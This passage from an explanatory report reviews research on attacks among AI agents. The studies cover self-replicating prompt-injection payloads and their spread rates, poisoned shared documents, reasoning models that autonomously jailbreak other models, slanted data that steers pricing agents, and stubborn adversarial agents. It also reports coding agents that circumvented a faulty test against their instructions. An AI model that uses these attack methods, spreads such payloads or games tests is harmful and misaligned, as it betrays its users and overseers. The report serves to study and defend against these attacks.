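A payload can keep spreading after it has lost its original meaning. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the beliefs from the coding project into the virus chain, three survived ten hops, but the agents at the end of the chain barely held the original beliefs. Each agent had retold the message in its own words and mixed it with the default instructions in its file, which tell it to be helpful. A payload about American dominance became a reminder that the agents depended on their Linux servers. Another, about AI supremacy, became a proposal to write monitoring scripts while waiting for humans to decide what they wanted.

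For an attacker with a particular goal, this is a failed attack. The evolutionary search found payloads that, like computer worms, rely on exact copying. They told each agent to reproduce the text word for word, and they kept both their content and their infection rate over many hops. An attacker can also avoid retelling by having agents pass on a web page or software package that contains the text. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports near-perfect copies over arbitrarily many hops with this method.

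Exact copying did not prevent all changes. In runs of 20 hops, some agents edited the text before saving it, and a few edited versions infected more agents than the original. One successful change credited the text to a named agent, which made it look legitimate. Another softened an order into a suggestion. No one designed these improvements, which persisted because only infected agents went on to the next hop. However, to make the versions easy to compare, the researchers deleted all files except the instruction file between hops, which forced the payload to travel in that file.

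Many of the payloads also used peculiar language about consciousness, persistence, resonance and networks of "nodes". This language would be an unreliable sign for a monitor to look for, because Kimi used the same themes about as often in payloads that had never gone through selection. The themes therefore mostly reflect how language models tend to write an idea meant to spread. Removing them weakened most of the harmful beliefs but usually made little difference to the action payloads.

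### Where the payload is stored

What happened after the context wipe depended mostly on which file contained the payload. The table gives Papadopoulos and colleagues' breakdown for the action payloads.

| Infected agent | Share of infected agents | Passed the payload on | Did not really try | Target did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
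| Payload in the persistent instruction file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Payload only in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent with the payload in its instruction file sees it at the start of every session. When the payload was in another file, the agent often overlooked or dismissed it. Most of the gap between the overall rates of 55% and 17% comes from agents that never made a proper attempt to pass the payload on. Among those that did, the payload got through 71% of the time from the instruction file and 55% of the time from other files. Making the instruction file read-only would therefore keep the payload out of the place it spreads from most often, but the agent could no longer revise its own standing instructions.

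Susceptibility also depended on an agent's task, persona and setting. Idle agents with an empty instruction file were the most susceptible. Coding tasks gave some protection, mainly because infected agents kept working on their project files and didn't spread the payload. A colourful personality didn't help, and an agent playing a pirate installed the unknown software while staying in character. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted messages less and were infected less often.

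The most effective measure was one paragraph added to the instruction file. It warned the agent that self-spreading ideas existed, and told it to refuse any request to do something and then pass the request on, since this was a sign of one. The action payloads stopped spreading completely. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to clean its own file. The researchers then ran the evolutionary search against warned Haiku agents for 15 generations, with more than 150 candidates, and none got beyond the first hop.

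This defence works because every payload the search could produce needed an explicit instruction to spread, which is what the warning describes. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a jailbreak, or a payload that makes agents spread it without telling them to, might get past the warning. They measured only infection. A warned agent might also refuse honest requests to pass on a message, such as a notice that every team should update a password, much as the defences that Peigné and colleagues tested made some agents less cooperative.

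### How many contacts an outbreak needs

Suppose that each infected agent meets c clean agents, and that each meeting passes on the payload with probability p. One infected agent then infects pc others on average, those infect (pc)² between them, and the nth round produces (pc)ⁿ new infections. The numbers grow if pc is greater than 1, so an outbreak needs

c > 1/p.

Epidemiologists call pc the reproduction number. Papadopoulos and colleagues give this rule as a rough guide, and their storage figures supply a value for p:

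p = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50.

The threshold is then about two contacts per agent. With three contacts, the tenth round would produce about 63 new infections for each original one, compared with about 0.001 with one contact. If p were only 0.05, each agent would have to meet more than twenty others for infections to grow.

A p of 0.50 describes payloads that had already won a contest, mostly against the models they had been tuned to. The formula also assumes that infectiousness stays the same from hop to hop. One candidate evolved against the warning infected about 5% of the agents it reached directly. Twenty contacts would be enough to sustain it under the formula, but it never made a second hop, so more contacts would not have sustained it.

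The formula also gives only an average. With three contacts and a p of 0.50, the first infected agent has about a one in eight chance of infecting nobody, which ends the outbreak at once. Repeated meetings with one agent can add only one infection, and growth slows as uninfected agents run out, as it did in Lee and Tiwari's town. A contact in the virus chain was a private conversation of up to ten turns each, often between agents with nothing else to do. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a finding that nearly all active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, become connected within a day but rarely answer one another. An agent there therefore has far fewer contacts if only conversations are counted.

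Recovery is also missing. An infected agent that meets four new agents a day makes 28 contacts in a week. If its operator restores its files every six hours, it makes only one contact between restorations, and a payload with a p of 0.50 dies out. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, treat recovery as one of three separate processes, along with the first appearance of unsafe behaviour and its spread. They gave agents a half-finished job in which an earlier agent had already chosen a prohibited course. The agents did harm in 40–95% of these cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks, so a model that seldom starts something harmful may still readily continue it. The experiment tested a single handover, not a chain of them. They also found that two supposedly separate test environments in a common coding tool could exchange data over a default network,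 so operators may not know how many contacts their agents have.

### Spread through shared files

Agents can infect each other without exchanging messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), every assistant worked for a different person, had a private memory and could not contact the others. Their users shared documents, as colleagues and friends do. One poisoned file put an attacker's goal into an assistant's memory, the assistant later wrote the goal into an unrelated document, and another person's assistant read that document. The goals ranged from preferring a brand of cola to repeatedly running software the attacker chose.

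In the main experiment, the attacker worked around drift by planting text that told each assistant to send everything it wrote through an outside web service. The attacker ran this service, which put a clean copy of the attack back into the document, so the assistant only had to retain the goal and the service. The researchers optimised the text separately for each model, then tested it twice in each of 36 simulated workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants.

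| Model | Assistants that took up the goal | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop | Chance of taking up the goal from one infected file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

Going by the last column alone, 1/p would be less than 1.5 for every model. But infected assistants often wrote clean documents, and few people read some of the documents they did contaminate, which held the attack back. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the attack reached 60–80% of the GPT-5.6 Luna assistants and nearly all of those running on the two weakest models. Agents infected early passed the attack on to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. More than half of all infected agents infected no others, while the fifth that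 infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions.

One document written by a DeepSeek assistant kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Cleaning an assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, because the next contaminated document the assistant reads can infect it again. It may be more useful to intervene at the few files that many people open.

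These results are much more worrying than those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, who concluded that mind viruses are a real but limited threat. However, conditions were more favorable to this attack. It needed a server that stayed online, and it ran in OpenClaw, which by default lets agents contact any public website and does not check what they save to memory. A list of approved websites would block the server. A classifier that checked for instructions from anyone other than the user caught every infected memory, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Stronger models mainly took more work to attack. The text for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs to develop, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second hop.

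### A simulated social network and a real one

A social network for agents seems like an ideal place for a self-copying message to spread. To test this safely, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook and had six agents fill it with posts. A clean agent then browsed the site, where the newest post contained the payload. If the agent became infected, the researchers wiped its context, moved the site's clock forward two hours and checked whether it would write an infectious post of its own.

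Some posts infected the first agent, but none led to a second infection, even with a harmless payload and an empty instruction file. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and they blended the payload with other things they had read. One agent, for example, turned a simple welcome ritual into an essay about the nature of arrival. The researchers got further only by adding conventional malware, an installation script that overwrote the agent's instruction file. That version passed its one-hop test about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, and it did not work on Haiku. The researchers did not test whether it could spread beyond one hop.

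They also looked for outbreaks on the real Moltbook, using 1.4 million posts collected up to 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they searched for phrases typical of self-spreading messages and had a model check the results, which left about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors. Several clusters looked like epidemics at first. The most prominent was a request to post in a certain forum and append the same request to all future posts. Seven accounts posting in step had produced most of this traffic, and the few other agents that complied stopped when those accounts did. A mock religion about crustaceans came closest to a real outbreak because it attracted more independent posts, but some of that interest may have come from the agents' owners, and fewer than ten other agents repeated its installation command.

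*Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts within 72 hours that contained injections aimed at AI readers. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) attributes the high-volume spam and injection campaigns it observed to human operators who had got around the site's checks. Flooding a site with posts is easier than designing a post that copies itself when any post can reach any agent. The search of Moltbook would have missed a payload that spread without the usual phrases, so it is better evidence against obvious outbreaks than against subtle ones.

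### Bias without visible content

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested a payload that no reader could recognise from the messages. Earlier research had found that unrelated text can shift a language model's preferences. For example, a liking for the number 613 makes the small model Qwen2.5-7B more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find those with the strongest effects. They then arranged six agents in a line, told the first to love a number and share this love, and let each agent talk to the next. Afterwards they asked every agent about its favourite animal. They excluded the fewer than 1% of conversations that had mentioned the target animal.

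Talking about any number changed the answers, so the fair comparison is with random numbers. With the ten numbers most closely linked to lions, the first agent named the lion on average 20 times as often as with a random number. The ratio fell to 6 for the second agent and about 2 for the sixth. The effect was weaker for most of the ten animals tested, and by the sixth agent it was statistically significant for only three of them. The bias weakens as it passes from agent to agent, whereas a text copied word for word can stay equally infectious.

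A bias towards lions is harmless, so the researchers also looked for numbers that affected how truthfully three agents answered a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. The third agent answered 74.6% of the questions correctly with the best numbers and 73.3% with the worst. Openly telling a single agent to answer badly lowered its score from 78.7% to 63.4%. The March version of *Thought Virus* had the subtitle "Viral Misalignment", but the ICML conference lists the paper with the newer subtitle "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits these results better.

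A filter for malicious content would find none in these conversations, and rewording the messages might not help, since the agents were already putting them in their own words. A monitor could still notice that the first agent was openly promoting a number for no evident reason, even without knowing what the number stood for. The link between the number and the animal is also specific to the model, so an agent built on a different model might come to like 613 and pass it on, but its opinion of lions would not change.

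## One model talking another out of its safety training

Suppose seller A's agent openly asks the buyer's agent to help write fake reviews of seller B's chairs. The buyer's agent recognizes that the request comes from a seller, and it has been trained to refuse. If seller A's agent persuades it to help anyway, that is a jailbreak. Unlike a prompt injection, a jailbreak can work even when the target has correctly identified who is asking, so labelling every message with its true source would do little to prevent one.

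Researchers mostly test jailbreaks by asking for help with crimes, weapons or self-harm, because nearly all developers train their models to refuse these requests. Business rivals would seldom want such help from each other's agents. The experiments measure how well these refusals hold up under pressure from another model, and refusals in commercial matters may be weaker or stronger.

### Four attackers and nine targets

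In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models as attackers. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Each attacker received one set of standing instructions to get the target to fulfil a specific harmful request. After a neutral greeting, the two models talked for ten turns without further human help. The target could see the whole conversation but not the attacker's reasoning, and it was told only that it was a helpful assistant.

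The 70 requests were split evenly across seven categories. Every attacker tried every request on all nine targets, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers also scored 100 replies, and their scores closely matched the models'.

The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target. Each request had 36 conversations with ten replies each, so one top-scoring reply in 360 was enough. Each attacker's figure is the share of requests on which it got such a reply from at least one target, and each target's figure is the share on which it gave one to at least one attacker.

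| Role | Model | Share of the 70 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | 13% |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Target | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Target | Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| Target | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Target | o4-mini | 34% |
| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

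The chance that a single conversation succeeded must have been much lower than 97%. It was at most 65%, the average of the four attackers' figures, because each figure already takes the best of nine conversations. Only 2.3% to 7.9% of individual replies got the top score, depending on the category, although these include replies from early turns, when the attacker was still making small talk.

The conversations made a difference. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3, the weakest target, gave a top-scoring answer to only 3 of the 70. The attackers mostly used flattery, claims of an educational or research purpose, and hypothetical scenarios, and they tended to escalate gradually. They ran without supervision, but their instructions, written by people, had already suggested most of these tactics. When the attacker was given only a brief order to jailbreak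 the target, it apparently failed.

### Does better reasoning make a better attacker?

Hagendorff and colleagues call their finding an "alignment regression", meaning that each more capable generation of models may make AI systems less safe overall, because its reasoning can be used against the safeguards of earlier models. This would happen only if better reasoning makes models better attackers and defences improve too slowly to compensate.

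The best evidence for the first part is a control experiment. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, the same instructions and tested it on ten of the requests. Only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. The average harm score was 0.89, compared with 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company. The researchers had chosen DeepSeek-V3 because its safeguards were weak and it would rarely refuse to attack, so its low scores show that weak safeguards alone do not make a strong attacker. This comparison was not in the study's 2025 preprint, and it strengthens the published version's case.

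But Qwen3 235B is also a reasoning model, and its average score of 0.55 was lower than DeepSeek-V3's. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The attackers' own safeguards also affected the results. DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew on ethical grounds once it had succeeded, whereas Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more. None of the attackers came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study didn't test whether a reasoning model with stronger safeguards would have taken part at all.

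So the study shows more than weak safeguards in some models, but it does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It also did not compare successive generations of models, so "regression" is a forecast. Claude 4 Sonnet's result suggests that defences can keep up, at least for a time. Adding a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received also helped a good deal. Only 5 of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 then led to a top-scoring reply. The researchers did not test whether the reminder made the targets less helpful with ordinary requests.

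### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) separated an attacker's ability from its willingness. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, which barely changed the models' general ability. They then tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, using four published attack methods and 50 harmful requests. The attacker had up to about 25 tries at each request, and the researchers kept the result of the best method for each pair.

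An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Because none of these attackers had safeguards, this is stronger evidence than Hagendorff and colleagues' that more capable models attack better. However, the exam measures general ability rather than reasoning in particular. Success correlated most strongly with scores in social sciences such as psychology. This may mean persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, but capable models score well in every subject, so the correlations were high in all of them.

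For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted the relation

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k·g + b, with g = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

Here, s is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once, a and t are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, and g is the capability gap, which is negative when the target is the stronger model. The slope k measures how quickly success changes with the gap. The constant b measures how vulnerable the target is to an attacker of equal ability, so it partly reflects the target's safety training.

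For their forecasts, they use median values of k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, leaving out four early Llama models that did not fit. These values do not match their own list of fits for individual targets. In that list, b is positive for 19 of the 23 remaining targets, with a median of 1.23. For o3, the most capable target, k is 1.01 and b is 0.73. The table shows both lines' predictions for an attacker that scores 62%, as the strongest attacker did.

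| Target's exam score | Gap g | Success, median line | Success, o3's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0 | 31% | 67% |
| 82% | −1 | 7% | 43% |
| 92% | −2 | 1.4% | 22% |
| 97% | −3 | 0.3% | 9% |

Every target in the list has a positive k, so success always falls as the target's lead over the attacker grows. The success rate at a given gap is much less certain. The two lines differ by a factor of six at a gap of −1. The fit for o3 is loose, and its value at a gap of zero is an extrapolation, because every attacker in the study was weaker than o3. When the gap was below −3.5, no attacker succeeded on more than 20% of requests.

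This makes the alignment regression more precise. A model that stays in service for years, as a purchasing agent or as a monitor of other agents, gets easier to jailbreak as new attackers appear. A new model is harder for existing attackers to jailbreak. If attackers and targets improve at the same pace, g and the success rate stay the same, unless safety training changes b. In the chair purchase, the firm would be most exposed if it ran its agent on an old or cheap model and the seller used a much better one.

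The rule has exceptions among both targets and attackers. The early Llama models were far more robust than their exam scores would predict, perhaps because of heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Small attackers can also do well if they are trained to jailbreak other models. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated with newer work, describes attackers with about a billion parameters that jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their exam would not measure this skill, but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

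### Frontier models in 2026

The target models in both studies are now old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three newer Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open Qwen models without safety training. At 27 and 32 billion parameters, they were probably much less capable than their targets. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the reply as harmful.

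The attacker used two methods against each of the three targets. In a tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a request, keeps the ones that come closest to working, and revises them. In one-shot persuasion, it rewords the request once and gets no feedback.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
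| Both methods | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

These low but persistent rates are about what one would expect from weak attackers against strong targets. It is more surprising that the newest model was the least robust. One would not expect that from capability alone, but a change in safety training could explain it. Franco also used a different attacker against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, which may account for some of the difference. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. If one or two votes are enough, Opus 4.8 is the least robust.

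Fable 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from not answering. It returned nothing in 44% of attempts, and when it did reply, it was about as easy to break as Opus 4.8. Returning nothing is an acceptable response to a harmful request, but a model that has to keep negotiating can't do it as freely. The models differed much more clearly under persuasion, even among the requests they answered. Disguising a request with codes or fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models tested this way. Franco did not include the filters and monitoring that companies place around their products, which would probably lower the success rates of all these attacks.

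A much smaller test, *ADVERSA* (2026), found a jailbreak in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and in one of five with each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Five conversations per model are too few to rank them. The attacker model also refused to write some of its messages to Gemini, so Gemini's apparent resistance was partly due to the attacker's refusals.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 3% may seem reassuring, but an agent can start another conversation at almost no cost. If every conversation has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n conversations is

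1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.03, this is 50% after 23 conversations, 78% after 50 and 95% after 100.

The true figure can be lower if the tries are not independent. A 3% success rate is usually an average over many requests, some of which may never work. If half the requests have a 6% chance and the other half have none, 50 tries at each request succeed on only 48% of them. In the extreme case, 3% of requests always work and the rest never do, so trying again gains nothing. Franco's results look uneven in this way. Success against Fable 5.1 reached 46% on requests about psychological manipulation, while some other kinds of request never worked. More than half of the tree-search successes against both Fable models came at the first of three steps, and each later step added fewer.

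An attacker that learns from its failures can do better than the formula. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 tasks. Most tasks involved planted instructions or the disclosure of confidential information, so only some resemble jailbreaks. The attacker could see all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the target started afresh each time. Attackers had succeeded in 0–1% of cases after one round. After 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% of cases against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

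The increase alone does not prove that the attackers learned. A true success rate of 0.5% per round could easily produce no first-round successes in the 315 cases for each target and still add up to about 7% over 15 independent rounds. A separate control on three of the tasks gives stronger evidence of learning. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 cases, while attackers that had the same number of tries but could not see the earlier ones succeeded in none.

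Memory can also help the target. In another test on three tasks, attackers succeeded in 57% of cases when the target had no memory of earlier attempts and in 31% when it did. Nearly all of this drop came from one task, writing up meeting notes. On a task where the target had to keep a password secret, successes fell only from 13 to 11 out of 18.

The password task is probably the closest to a seller trying to get a secret from a buyer's agent, such as the most the buyer's firm will pay. In one case Opus refused a direct request for the password, then included it in an explanation of how to format a connection address. In a larger test with Opus as the attacker, Opus as the target revealed the secret in 38 of 60 cases, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini. Yet Opus had the lowest rate of successful attacks across all tasks, so an average over many tasks may be a poor guide to the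 one task that matters to a particular firm.

A successful attack can take many attempts to find, but it is easier to reuse. When Jain and colleagues replayed message sequences that had already worked, they succeeded 67% of the time against the same model and 12% of the time against the other two. A seller whose customers all run their purchasing agents on one model could therefore develop an attack on a single customer, or on its own copy of the model, and reuse it on the rest.

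## Steering another agent without giving it instructions

Prompt injections and jailbreaks contain a request, which a well-trained agent can recognise and refuse. A message that only supplies information contains no request to refuse. If seller A writes in its catalogue that chair prices are about to rise, the buyer's agent may accept a higher quote today while still following only its own firm's instructions.

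The usual safety rules do not stop an agent from being steered by misleading information. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a typical rule that a model should use outside content "as information, not as instructions". An agent that acts on a slanted market report is still following that rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that separating instructions from data is unlikely to be enough, since bad data can mislead an agent that ignores every outside instruction. In tests reported in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that presented untrusted data as trusted often succeeded, even against defences that stop injected instructions.

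### Three kinds of edit to a rival's market data

Lee and Park measured how much such information can change the prices an agent sets. They used the repeated price game described earlier, with 300 rounds per run and usually five runs per condition. Unlike the agents in the study by Fish and colleagues, theirs knew the demand formula and all its values, which was enough to work out a sensible price. The agents also saw the prices of the last five rounds and their own profits. The attacking firm could edit this market data before its rival's agent read it, but could not change the agent's standing instructions.

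It had three kinds of edit:

- Number format (seven versions). The competitor's price appears in cents or in words, with more or fewer decimals, or with a note such as its margin over cost. Some of these edits slightly change the information as well as its appearance.
- Order (five versions). The firms appear in a different order in each line of the price history.
- Commentary (six versions). One sentence about the market appears above the price history, for example that competitors have been cutting prices.

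The commentary had the largest effect, especially a sentence saying that the market was stagnating and demand was weakening, although demand in the simulation never changed. It moved the profit index Δ of the small open model Gemma-9B from −0.151 to −3.838.

A Δ of 0 already means competitive profits, so −3.838 is far worse than fierce competition. Converting it back into money gives an average profit per seller and round of

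0.2229 − 3.838 × (0.3375 − 0.2229) ≈ −0.217.

Sellers in this game have no fixed costs, so they can make a loss only by selling below cost. Assuming both sellers charged the same price, that price would have been about 0.57 for a product that costs 1.00 to supply, close to the simulation's minimum of 0.50. Even a true report of weak demand would not justify such a low price, because an agent could have done better by charging so much that nobody bought anything.

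The table shows the effect of the same sentence on all twelve models in markets with two sellers. Sellers break even at a Δ of about −1.95.

| Model | Δ without the sentence | Δ with the sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | −3.69 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −1.85 | −1.89 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −2.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.05 | −1.83 | −1.88 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −2.70 |
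| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.53 | −1.92 | −1.39 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.45 | −1.90 | −0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | −1.60 | −1.94 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | −2.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | −2.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | −1.13 |

Lee and Park conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust. This is right if robustness is measured by the change in Δ, since Llama 70B lost more than Qwen 7B. But some of the small changes are misleading, such as Gemma 27B's, which was small because the model was earning almost nothing before the attack. The final values show a clearer pattern, in which the four smallest models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sold at a loss, while all the others stopped at or above break-even. The larger models seem to have retained the principle that a price should cover its cost, though for most of them the sentence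 still eliminated nearly all profit.

### Was it the gloom or just the extra text?

Language models can react to any change in a prompt, so Lee and Park also tested three neutral sentences in the same place. One said only that the market consisted of firms setting prices over a series of rounds. Across three small models, none of the nine comparisons with an unedited prompt showed a significant effect. The gloomy sentence lowered Δ by 1.12 to 4.31 more than the neutral ones. For Llama 8B, however, the neutral sentences taken together lowered Δ by 0.74, so extra text alone may have some effect on that model.

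The direction of the effect is hard to predict. A sentence saying that the market was stabilising and demand steady raised Qwen 7B's Δ by 0.97, but it lowered GPT-4o mini's from 0.59 to −1.89, almost as far as the gloomy sentence did. An attacker would have to test its wording on a copy of the rival's model first.

The attacking firm would also have to consider its own profits, because its agent followed the rival's price down despite seeing only honest data. In markets with two sellers, the untouched seller's price moved 83–99% as far as the target's. Keeping its price up would hardly have helped. By the demand formula, a seller that stayed at the competitive price of 1.473 while its rival charged 0.57 would earn about 0.012 per round instead of 0.223. Customers gain, at least while the low prices last. The attacker would need some later benefit, such as the rival leaving the market, which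 the simulation does not include.

Edits that raise prices would suit an attacker better. Changing the number format raised Llama 8B's Δ by 1.28 on average, and changing the order of the firms raised it by 0.99. These results are uncertain, though, because Llama 8B's Δ without any attack was −1.19 in the main runs and 0.79 in the runs for the neutral sentences, a larger difference than either edit made. The effect of the gloomy sentence is much more reliable, since it lowered Δ to −3 or below in both sets of runs.

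All this assumes that one firm can edit what its rival's agent reads. A firm with that much access could falsify the prices instead, but slanted commentary leaves every figure correct, so a check of the data against its source would find nothing wrong. Slanted commentary may also need the least access, since an agent that reads trade news will read whatever its competitors get published there.

### Cleaning the data or limiting the price

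One of the two defences Lee and Park tried, input canonicalisation, puts the market data into a standard form before the agent reads it. Their program deleted lines labelled as market signals, stripped out dollar signs and notes about margins, and converted cents to dollars. This removed the gloomy sentence, and Gemma 9B ended at a Δ of 0.36 and Llama 8B at −0.21. But the program was written to look for that label, so a sentence under another heading would presumably have got through. It also did not convert prices written in words or restore the order of the firms. The more basic problem is that some commentary is true, and an agent that is never told about falling demand will set the wrong price when demand does fall.

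Decision boundary anchoring restricts the agent's answer without changing the data. The agent's instructions prohibit a price that is below cost, moves by more than 15% in a round, or falls outside the range from 1.00 to 2.50, and a program enforces these limits. Under the gloomy sentence, the limits turned the four smallest models' losses into profits close to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with the limits (−1.09) than without them (−0.41).

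The limits also changed the market when nobody was attacking it. In one set of runs, Qwen 7B's Δ rose from −1.52 to 0.84, close to monopoly profits. Perhaps the agent takes a range that extends to 2.50 as a sign that high prices are normal. Whatever the reason, limits that protect the firm would raise prices for its customers. The researchers could choose a sensible range because they knew the competitive and monopoly prices. A real firm usually knows its costs but not those two prices.

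Telling an agent to disregard slanted wording may not work either. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) studied how a tool's description affected how unpleasant models rated a task. Telling the models to treat the wording as cosmetic did not remove its effect, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded to that instruction by not using the tool at all. These were ratings rather than business decisions, but they suggest that a model cannot simply choose not to be influenced by something it has read.

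Detecting the edits was easier than resisting them. Lee and Park trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four small models. In all eleven cases they could evaluate, the classifiers perfectly separated edited from unedited inputs. But the classifiers were trained on the same edits and detect only that the input has changed, so honest bad news might trigger them too.

Most of the twelve models date from 2024, and none is a current frontier model. Some evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of steering, in which agents copy what seems to have worked for others. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports on experiments that Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran with six advanced models. Coding agents faced a defective automated test and had instructions not to circumvent it. In one team experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing that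 the grading system had accepted another agent's shortcut, compared with 4% of those whose shared records contained only legitimate work. Susceptibility again varied by model. In all 84 trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted shortcut, it recognised that the test was faulty.

### An agent that never changes its mind

An attacker without access to anyone's data can still try to persuade other agents. Suppose the chair-buying firm leaves the choice of supplier to a group of agents from different providers, and one provider has configured its agent to favour seller A. As the researcher Samira Abedini explains in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), such an agent keeps advocating one position through the ordinary channels, without taking control of the others or changing their instructions.

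Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to study how people's opinions change in a group. In its simplest form, each agent i updates its opinion x in every round t as follows:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

Here, x can stand for the probability that the agent gives to a wrong answer. λ measures how strongly the agent holds to its initial opinion x(0), from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The weights w_ij measure how much attention agent i gives to each other agent j, and they add up to 1. The researchers' full version has another term for how much of its current opinion an agent keeps from round to round, which slows changes and strengthens any attachment to the initial opinion.

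Take two honest agents that start at 0 and an attacker that stays at 1 whatever the others say. Each honest agent gives half its attention to the attacker and half to the other honest agent. Because the two are in the same position, they always share the same opinion x, and it stops changing when

x = (1 − λ)(½ + ½x), which gives x = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.4, the honest agents move to 0.30 after one round and 0.39 after two, then settle at about 0.43, so they still favour the right answer. With λ = 0, they move to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and eventually approach 1, because each honest agent's support for the right answer weakens every round while the attacker never changes its position. The honest agents stay below one half only if λ is greater than one third.

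More honest agents help, but only if they have some attachment to their own view. With n honest agents that all listen equally to everyone else, the resting point is

x = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ(n − 1)).

For λ = 0.4, this falls from 0.43 with two honest agents to 0.23 with five. For λ = 0, it is 1 regardless of the number of honest agents.

The attacker's influence also depends on its position in the network. If the attacker is at the hub of a star, the honest agents hear from nobody else, and with λ = 0.4 they settle at 0.60 however many there are. If it is at one of the points of a six-agent star, its opinion has to pass through an honest hub, and the honest agents end at about 0.11 on average. Many companies build agent systems around a central orchestrator, which would be a very good position for an attacker.

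### How well the model fits real agents

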